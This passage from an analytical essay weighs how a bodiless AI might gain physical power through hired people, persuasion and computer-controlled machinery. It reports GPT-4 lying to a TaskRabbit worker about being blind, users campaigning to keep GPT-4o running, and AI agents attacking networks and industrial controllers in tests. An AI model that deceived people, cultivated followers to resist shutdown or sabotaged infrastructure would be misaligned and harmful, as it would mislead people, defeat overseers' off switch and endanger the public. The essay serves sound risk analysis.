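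Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that differences between people are a poor guide to what greater intelligence could do, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times the normal size or ten thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky prefers to compare chimpanzees with people, since the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee are no reason to conclude that humans can't reach the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything that people had learned about it.

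Neither comparison refutes all of Chollet's argument. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as we do and couldn't reach the Moon, so the chimpanzee comparison shows that intelligence is necessary for that kind of power, but not that it is enough. In Go, both players get the same stones, and every legal move takes effect. The game tests how well players use their effectors, but not whether they can obtain them.

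Chollet's other argument is that when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, and that a limit can exist and still be far too high to protect anyone. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster, not a thousand. A rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows what this guess implies. If a share w of the work can't go any faster, and thinking speeds up a thousandfold, then

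overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / 1,000)

A speed-up of 50 means w is about 2%. If w is 10%, the speed-up is about 10, and if w is 50%, because half the work is waiting for deliveries, concrete to set or people to reply, the speed-up is about 2. Much of the disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky is about the size of w. It must be very different for writing software and for building a power station, and people can measure it for particular kinds of work.

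The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) applies the claim to rulers in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists ought to be running the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to sceptics, objects that powerful people do get as much intelligence as they can, by hiring physicists. But that shows only that power can buy intelligence, and the worry about AI is that intelligence could obtain power.

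Patel doesn't conclude that AI is harmless. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce. This outcome resembles Karnofsky's planet without the hostility, and it would put many effectors under AI's control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a more practical conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and say that people owe theirs to technology, because human bodies and brains have hardly changed since prehistory. They accept that AI will become more and more capable but deny that this must make it powerful. They want people to prevent that with measures such as monitoring,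 automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its job requires. They leave military AI out of their analysis, a large exception here because an army may connect an AI directly to weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI is not normal technology* replies that this is true almost by definition, since any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the pair. In chess, teams of a human and a computer used to beat computers playing alone, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing. If the AI is the opponent, people would also be relying on other AIs for help, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on those AIs staying loyal, just as Karnofsky's depends on them defecting.

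The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they give people more time. It doubts they would work against a much cleverer AI, and it thinks "cleverer" has a clear enough meaning. Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe people are already close to the limit in both. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and notes that the best forecasting methods have improved several times since the 1980s.

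The prediction about forecasting now looks less certain. According to *AI is not normal technology*, language models forecast better than the median member of the public and are about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute projects that the models will catch up by mid-2027. To refute the prediction, they would have to clearly outperform superforecasters, not just match them.

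On persuasion, the same essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates. That doesn't test the prediction, because people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier study, in which people could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. An AI that acts through people would sometimes need them to risk their jobs or freedom.

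## People as the arms: AI that hires, asks and persuades

The best-documented jobs that people have done for AI systems include solving puzzles on a website, gathering in a park, restocking an office fridge and releasing a lobster into the sea. None of these put anyone's career or freedom at risk. In most cases, other people had already given the AI system the accounts, money or helpers it needed, so how much of the work the AI did should be judged case by case.

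### The TaskRabbit test

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, testers from the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, examined whether an early version could gather resources and copy itself. In one run, it hired a worker through TaskRabbit to help with CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Joseph Cox, in Vice, quoted the last line of the published description: "The human then provides the results." Many people took the story as proof that an AI could already use a person as its hands.

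The testers later published a log of the run, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, which makes the feat look less impressive. They had told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that it should hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model couldn't operate a browser, so a researcher followed its commands, typing and clicking for it, and described each page to it in text.

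The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within minutes. But logging in to the new account required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have seen the pictures either. The researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, a second appeared, and then the worker asked the question about robots. By the time the model sent its thanks, a five-star review and a 10% tip, the second puzzle had timed out. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again and ended the run, so the model never logged in.

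ARC Evals gave this help on purpose, to explore abilities slightly beyond those of models at the time, and dropped such hints from its later tests. But the model wrote every message to the worker and made up the false excuse unprompted. The run is therefore good evidence that a 2023 model could manage a short, non-physical paid job by text, though not that it could have obtained the money and accounts. AI agents can now operate browsers without a person typing for them, but they still need a bank card.

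### A park, a parade and a shop

In a public experiment called AI Village, the website AI Digest gives several AI agents a computer each, internet access and a group chat that human visitors can join. In 2025, four of the agents, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set themselves the goal of writing a story and celebrating it in person with 100 people. On 18 June, 23 people met in Dolores Park in San Francisco, where they heard the story and voted on how it should continue. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* calls this the first AI-organised event.

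The agents wrote the story, made the slides, website and sign-up form, and advertised the event on Twitter. Through one of their tweets they found a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, who ran the event on the day. They struggled to find a venue, and sent a total of eight emails to venues in 26 days. One venue's price was $7,500, but the agents had no money, because OpenAI's o3 had made up their budget. They couldn't make phone calls, and most of them couldn't get past picture CAPTCHAs. They also spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had invented, while human visitors kept telling them it had never existed. By day 20, the staff had to ask them to stop looking for venues and pick a park.

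The agents only had to persuade people to do something easy. The event was free and in a public park, and most of the guests presumably came because AI had organised it. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* records that 15 people attended an AI Village showcase in the same city about a year later. The models had improved a great deal by then, but attendance at such events probably depends more on how many people find AI agents entertaining.

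A much larger crowd gathered in the centre of Dublin on 31 October 2024 for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, because a website had advertised it. If Anyone Builds It cites this as a language model that brought out hundreds of people "without even trying". But people ran the website and other people passed the news on, so the model wrote some of the text at most. The incident shows that a crowd will travel across a city because of a web page that few of them have checked, but not that an AI could get a crowd to a place of its choosing, since nobody chose this outcome.

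Running a shop is a better test, because the agent has to get people to do useful things week after week. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It decided what to stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. When it needed physical work done, it emailed Andon Labs, which had set up the experiment with Anthropic, and Andon's staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into giving them discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

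Anthropic reported on a second phase that December. Newer models with better software had mostly stopped losing money, and the business had spread to New York and London. But the same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a similar machine in its own newsroom had lost hundreds of dollars after reporters persuaded the AI to give its stock away.

People reliably restocked the shelves in these shops when the AI asked them to, but Andon Labs had arranged for that labour in advance, and its staff had every reason to cooperate. The AI was weaker in dealing with customers, who influenced it through the same messages it used to influence people. Unlike an arm, which can't persuade the brain, a customer can talk the AI into something like giving away a games console.

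### Sign-ups and jobs on RentAHuman

An AI without prearranged helpers can now look for them on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. Its home page includes the line "Give your AI a body." An agent can connect to the site directly through software, search for workers by skill and location, post a task with a price, and pay when it receives proof that the work is done.

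Many people want the work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites the platform's own figures, which put the number of registered workers at 539,000 within two weeks of opening. By July the site reported more than 776,000 sign-ups, and its home page in December advertises over 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of jobs those people have done.

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, and half a million people were waiting for work on the site. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but only two of those had a worker recorded. A requester can close a listing without hiring anyone, so "completed" doesn't mean that somebody did the job. The site was only weeks old, and the data came from a single afternoon.

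A larger snapshot, taken on 31 May for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), covered 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Removing advertisements and other posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything left 779 tasks. Only 72 of these carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and they came from 20 account names. Three-quarters of the 72 involved doing something in the physical world, compared with 45% of the tasks labelled as coming from a human.

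Those labels don't reliably distinguish humans from agents. In February, about a third of the listings had arrived through software connections instead of the website, yet the site labelled all of them as coming from a human. Some of the 676 "human" tasks in May may therefore have come from agents. But a person can also post through a software connection, and an account with a bot's name may be run by a person. We can't tell from either snapshot how many tasks an AI thought of and posted by itself.

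If the May labels are roughly right, the site had about 10,000 registered people for every task from an agent. Rival sites were doing worse. YeckehZaare found one listing on one and none on another, and four in total when he looked again in August. So the shortage in 2026 was of AI employers, and we can't infer much from these figures about how many people would refuse an AI's offer, because most of the people registered never received one.

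Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour, but none contacted him. He then applied for tasks. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages within 24 hours. He earned nothing in two days.

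In March 2026, a bot hired a man named Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez to set a lobster free, though Futurism reports that the job wasn't strictly automated. He posted film of the lobster walking on the sea floor and complained that he had worked for two days without getting paid. The bot's handlers told Futurism that the $270 had gone out, but that there might have been a problem because RentAHuman "barely works for human users".

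Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, lists data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat among the company's current projects in its online profile, *RentAHuman*. The founder also says that two weeks in, revenue was $20,000 a month from 500,000 users, or four cents per user.

Most of the tasks are small. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer who signed up for the website lists several: checking that a shop address exists, holding up a sign for a photograph, filming an hour of ordinary life and watering a dry-looking tree. All of these would be hard for a program with no body, but each took only a short message and a modest payment to arrange. In February, the median price was $25 per worker.

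### How well AI persuades

An AI could pay people for work they are happy to do for money. To get them to do anything else, it would have to change their minds, and researchers have measured how well AI can do this.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled humans. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human who tried to change that rating, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than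 the debaters.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

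The fourth experiment comes closer to testing whether an AI can get somebody to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked with one of 18 professional canvassers from a British company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group talked about something else. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, roughly three times as much.

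This result involved real money, but it was an easy test of an AI's ability to get things done. The request was for a good cause, the most participants could lose was a pound that the researchers had just given them, and they had agreed to sit through the conversation. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or faces. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The effect on political opinions lasted longer but shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

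Outside an experiment, an AI first has to get people into such a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to wait for a natural chance to raise a subject. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and the other usual features, and paid American voters to use it for a month to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

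The single open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument changed it by only 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the difference comes from how rarely the covert chatbot had occasion to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it do so, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday subjects like jobs and money. They then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the home page, and by the end 60% of users had seen a mention.

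Exposure isn't the whole explanation, though. On the researchers' combined scale of attitudes, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If we assume that the people who never saw a mention didn't change, the effect on those who did must have been

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

The open conversation's effect was 0.36, still more than six times as large, so a few passing remarks over two months evidently have much less effect than 15 minutes of argument.

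These results are reassuring about an AI that tries to shift a whole country's opinions without anyone noticing, but less so about one that needs people to do physical tasks. Such an AI can make its request openly, as an employer or a fundraiser does, and on a site like RentAHuman people come looking for the work. An AI that wants one parcel delivered also needs only one person to agree, whereas Velez and colleagues measured the average change across more than a thousand people.

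### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people have acted on an AI's behalf without being asked. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced a newer model. Many users had grown attached to the old model, which flattered them a lot, and they protested so loudly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. According to If Anyone Builds It, this surprised some of the company's researchers. The book raises the question of what a clever AI could achieve if it deliberately tried to win such supporters.

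The campaign got OpenAI to switch GPT-4o back on, which is a result that would matter to an AI that wanted to survive. That is a serious concern for anyone who relies on the off switch. But the users were defending a product they liked, and all they had to do was spend some time writing posts. They weren't taking orders from GPT-4o, and it couldn't have redirected them to another cause just because they were fond of it. Many of them would probably have been alarmed if it had tried. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests, so the campaign kept it available for about six more months.

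A smarter AI might deliberately build this kind of loyalty and then use it. Unlike a human cult leader, it could talk with each follower for hours every day. No experiment has tested how far such followers would go, and it would be hard to design an ethical one. The donation experiment is a poor guide because it involved strangers and a ten-minute chat.

### What kind of arm a person makes

People can in some ways do physical work for an AI much better than robots can. A plumber has hands, tools, a van and years of practice, and can deal with a stuck valve that the instructions didn't mention. An AI could also supply knowledge that a worker lacks, which would widen the pool of useful workers. Somebody who has never repaired a pump could repair one with good enough directions. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has described a future in which AI can do everything except physical work,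 and people with earphones and camera glasses carry out its instructions step by step. Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"* (2025) takes its title from his phrase for them. His colleague Sholto Douglas added that this wasn't necessarily what the AIs would want.

People are slow by a computer's standards, as the expired CAPTCHA showed. They also make mistakes, and some claim to have done work that they haven't. An AI that hires a stranger can't see the result, so it has to ask for evidence, such as a photograph, which is easy to fake. In the May snapshot of RentAHuman, accounts labelled as agents or bots asked for a photograph in 57% of their tasks, compared with 35% for accounts labelled as human. YeckehZaare warns that these figures come from very few accounts.

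An AI that hires people also needs a way to pay them. The TaskRabbit testers supplied a debit card, Andon Labs supplied the staff, and the AI Village agents had no money and could barely get started. RentAHuman pays its workers through ordinary cards and bank transfers, as JURIST points out, and those systems already exclude many people. The lawyer who signed up lives in Iran, and the site told him during registration that its tasks weren't available there. Banks and marketplaces can exclude a customer in the same way if they know what to look for. An AI may earn its own money through remote work, but it will usually need an account in a person's or company's name to receive it.

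The greatest limit on people as arms is that they can refuse, and then tell somebody. Suppose that a share p of the people an AI asks will agree to do a job, and a share r will report the request to the police or the website. To find one recruit, the AI has to ask 1/p people on average, so it can expect

reports per recruit = r / p

If half the people an AI asks will deliver a parcel and one in ten thousand reports the request as suspicious, the AI can hire 5,000 couriers for each report. If the job is plainly a serious crime, perhaps one person in a thousand would agree and one in twenty would report it. The AI would then be reported 50 times for each person it recruits. These numbers are invented, but as a job gets worse, the share of people who agree surely falls and the share who report it rises, so the ratio between them changes much faster than either share.

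Secrecy is harder to keep in a larger group. If each member has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of members. That is 95% for one person, 60% for ten and about 8% for fifty. Human conspirators manage the same problem with loyalty and fear. *If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI that pays, tricks or blackmails people with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison is partly fair, but those bosses, like the dictators, already had an organisation to command.

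This arithmetic holds only if people understand what they are part of. JURIST raises the concern that they may not, since a worker who sees only one small errand has no reason to refuse or report it. This is the most serious objection to relying on people's consciences. It is also unclear who would be responsible, because the law doesn't recognise an AI agent as a person who can sign a contract or stand trial. The workers would have no criminal intent, and the agent's owner might not have foreseen what it did.

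A marketplace is better placed than its workers to notice, because it can see all of a customer's listings together. Even simple checks can help. When Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven screening rules on the 303 February listings, the rules flagged 52 as suspicious, with only one false alarm. They had written the rules after reading those same listings, which inflates the result, and somebody who knew the rules could try to word a listing to avoid them. But RentAHuman apparently had no such checks at the time, so there was room for easy improvements. Hiding a job's purpose also has a drawback for the AI. Workers who know less are less able to use their own judgement when something goes wrong, and that judgement is much of what makes a person more useful than a machine.

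All this applies mainly to strangers. An employee normally does the jobs on the day's schedule without asking who wrote it, and somebody who restocks a shop for an AI manager is in much the same position. A company that lets an AI instruct its staff already pays them and has their trust, so they have little reason to be suspicious of an ordinary-looking order. They would still balk at an obvious crime, but for work that looks normal, an AI with a manager's job can use people as its arms far more effectively than one that has to advertise for them.

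## Machinery that computers already control

Computers already run many of the pumps, valves, turbines and switches that supply people with water, fuel and electricity, so anyone who controls the right computer can move heavy machinery without a robot. These machines can't refuse an order or report it, as a worker could. The forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is named partly after the best-known case, in which software wrecked equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant. People planned that attack and the later ones on Ukraine's power grid and an American pipeline. None of these is an example of an AI acting by itself, but they show what code can do to machinery and how much work such attacks took before AI could help.

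### How a command becomes a movement

An industrial control system is the set of computers that runs physical machinery. The computer closest to the machinery is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is small, sturdy and wired to sensors and to motors, valves or switches. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the PLC's work as a loop. The PLC reads the sensors, works out what to do from its program and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the equipment. The equipment responds, the sensor readings change, and the PLC starts again.

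A PLC can keep the water in a tank three metres deep. If a sensor measures 2.8 metres, the PLC compares this with the setting of three and closes an electrical contact, which starts the pump. When the water reaches three metres, the PLC opens the contact and the pump stops. An operator in a control room, perhaps many miles away, can watch the level on a screen and change the setting. Any other person or AI system that gets access to the same network link can do this too.

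The loop also makes a pump harder to misuse than a website. Zhou and colleagues point out that a PLC may accept an intruder's change and then overwrite it, or that the change may be to a value unrelated to the process. Even a change that reaches the pump may be too brief to matter. Many plants also have protection that no network message can switch off, such as an overflow pipe or a valve that opens by itself under pressure. To cause lasting damage, an intruder has to understand the particular plant as well as how to break into computers.

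### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, thin cylinders that spin extremely fast to separate the uranium that reactors and bombs need from the rest. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges for less than an hour at a time, weeks apart, while the control-room screens kept showing normal values. Centrifuges broke, and the engineers had no obvious reason to suspect the software.

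The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that monitors nuclear programmes, used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of the replaced centrifuges Stuxnet broke, because that model often failed anyway. In a 2013 study of the operation, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that it delayed the nuclear programme only slightly. Iran had spare centrifuges, and its output of enriched uranium continued to grow.

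This modest result took a lot of work. The security company Symantec, which analyzed the code, estimated that five to ten programmers had spent six months on it, not counting testers and managers. They used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft didn't know about. Symantec later found an older version already circulating in 2007. The attackers also needed experts on Siemens controllers and centrifuges, and spies to find out how Iran had connected the two. The *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel built the worm together and tested it on real centrifuges of the same design, though neither government has officially admitted this.

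The attackers also needed a person to carry the software in, knowingly or not, because the control computers at Natanz had no internet connection. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had done this. An AI that wanted to attack such a plant would need the same kind of help, which strangers are likely to refuse.

Once inside, however, Stuxnet worked without instructions from anyone. It checked whether it had reached the right equipment and did nothing to the machinery if it hadn't. By September 2010 it had spread to about 100,000 computers, but the only physical damage anyone has linked to it was at Natanz. The attackers wanted to limit the damage to that plant, but the result also shows how closely they had to fit the software to it.

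### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off the electricity of about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. US government investigators who interviewed the companies' staff reported that the intruders had broken into the office computers months earlier, using emails with infected attachments, and had collected passwords and studied how the control rooms worked. On 23 December, they used the companies' own remote-control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Some operators could only watch as the cursor moved across the screen. The intruders also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't get through.

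The power was back within about six hours, and ordinary storms often cut off more people for longer. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which worked because the breakers had only been switched off and the power lines were undamaged. The intruders had also ruined communications equipment at the substations, so the companies took much longer to recover remote control and ran parts of the network by hand for months.

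The second attack came on 17 December 2016, at a single large substation north of Kyiv. It cut off about a fifth of the electricity the city was using that night, and engineers restored the supply by hand in a little over an hour. Although this blackout was shorter than the first, the attack used more advanced software. The software sent commands to the breakers itself, in the grid's own communication formats, so the intruders didn't need a person clicking at each screen.

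Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that engineers would cause physical damage when they switched the power back on. He attributed the failure of this plan to mistakes in the attackers' software. If he is right, a more careful attacker might have caused not just an hour's blackout but the destruction of equipment that takes months to replace.

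In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, among others. The officers were professionals with government funding and plenty of time to prepare. Yet when Russia began trying to cut off Ukraine's electricity for whole winters in October 2022, it relied mainly on missiles and drones, which destroy transformers and can leave millions of people without power.

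### A pipeline that its owner switched off

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide locked the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said there was no indication that the attack had reached the computers that run the pipeline. The company still shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in just over an hour, because it couldn't be sure how far the intruders had got.

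The pipeline stayed shut for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out. Joseph Blount, who ran the company, told the Senate that the criminals had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. He had paid them about $4.4 million.

This attack took far less expertise than Stuxnet and disrupted far more people's lives. The criminals didn't need to know anything about pumps, because the company's own staff shut the pumps down. An intruder who only wants to stop machinery may just have to make its owners doubt that it is safe to run. But this kind of shutdown is easy to reverse. The pipeline was intact, so the company could restart it once it was confident enough that it was safe.

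### AI on a company network

AI can now do much of the work of breaking into computer networks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, measures this ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that models try to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

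AISI then built Zero Energy, which despite its name is another company network, not a power station. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

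GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, which is less than Britain's minimum wage. Its predecessor took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. No security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

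The missing safeguards matter a lot to a criminal who has only the public version, but they matter less for judging what the model can do. The missing defenders matter more for that, since a good security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out. The head start makes it harder to judge how difficult the range was. Even so, a model had first beaten the weakly defended network only eight months earlier.

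Outside the laboratory, the evidence has changed quickly. In early November, officials were warning that AI was uncovering huge numbers of software flaws, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary precautions could therefore have prevented many of these attacks, but they could also have prevented the Colonial Pipeline attack, which relied on an old password.

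### From the office to the pump

A company's office network consists mostly of ordinary computers for email, payroll and files, and they run the same software as offices all over the world. The network that controls its machinery is much less standardized. Zhou and colleagues describe a pump command that has a name on one make of programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that runs industrial equipment, and only a number on another. Owners often put barriers between the two networks, and some plants keep the machinery off the internet entirely. An intruder in the office network can steal or lock files, but an intruder in the machinery network has to create a physical condition and maintain it.

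For years, the expertise and effort this takes discouraged many hackers. Security specialists now think AI is removing that obstacle, while also helping defenders, as Alspach (2026) describes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. ("OT" stands for operational technology, the industry's name for computers that run machinery.)

AISI also tests models on Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But The Decoder notes that both got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the control system, so their failures are weak evidence about whether they could handle the machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network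 was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the last stage separately. They gave AI agents a network connection to real commercial PLCs running simulated machinery. Each agent knew what the process was and what harm it should cause, but had to find out how to communicate with the PLC and which values mattered. The researchers used five language models, four PLCs and four processes, for 240 runs in total. They counted a run as a success only if the harmful condition lasted, based on separate recordings rather than the agent's own account.

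The agents succeeded in 75 runs, or 31%, including at least one with every combination of PLC and process. The runs took about half an hour on average. In 98 of them, the agent never got a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, it changed something that affected the process but couldn't sustain the harm. A test that counted every command the PLC accepted as a success would therefore have exaggerated the physical danger from these agents.

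Agents also did better when they could see more of the process. Among runs that got as far as a relevant change, 64% succeeded with more information and 44% with less. An AI that acts through machinery needs a way to sense what the machinery is doing, as a brain needs nerves from the hand.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested whether AI models could get from the edge of a network to moving equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models achieved every objective in eight scenarios and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Booz Allen sells security services and ran the test itself, so an independent repetition would be useful. The result still suggests that an attacker could get from a computer to a machine without a team like Stuxnet's.

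These tests don't show that an AI could repeat Stuxnet in 16 minutes, because none of them involved everything Stuxnet required. Its makers had to learn the layout of a secret plant, reach computers that were cut off from outside networks, and hide the sabotage for months from engineers who were looking for the cause of the damage. But most water companies are much easier targets than Natanz, and an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can skip the hiding, which was the most difficult part.

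Hackers have begun to use AI against such targets. In August 2026 the NSA, CISA and other US agencies warned about attacks on Siemens PLCs (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). In November an industry coalition's report cited CISA's warnings that attackers use AI to write scripts for attacking controllers. The attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and equipment left exposed to the internet (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). In these cases a person still chooses the target and relies on the AI for skill they lack.

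### Breaking and building

An AI with no body can use connected machinery as its arm, without needing a robot or a person who might refuse. The strongest reason for calm is that the damage in all these cases was limited and people could repair it. Iran installed new centrifuges, Ukrainian engineers closed the breakers and Colonial reopened its pipeline.

But repairs depend on people who know how to run the system without its computers. Ukraine's engineers were used to operating their grid's old equipment by hand, and many modern plants may not manage so well. The IT Nerd cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

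Repairs also depend on help from places that are still working. The 2015 attackers hit only three Ukrainian companies, and skilled attackers have always been scarce. If an AI can run many copies of itself, it could attack hundreds of companies at once, leaving them to compete for the same engineers and spare parts. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. But every plant is different, so the copies would have to work out each one separately, and everyone else would be on guard after the first few failures. No one has tested an attack on that scale, and we can't tell from existing cases how it would end.

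Breaking things is also much easier than building them. Suppose a factory has 100 machines and stops if any one of them fails. An intruder with an independent 3% chance of disabling each machine has a good chance of stopping the factory:

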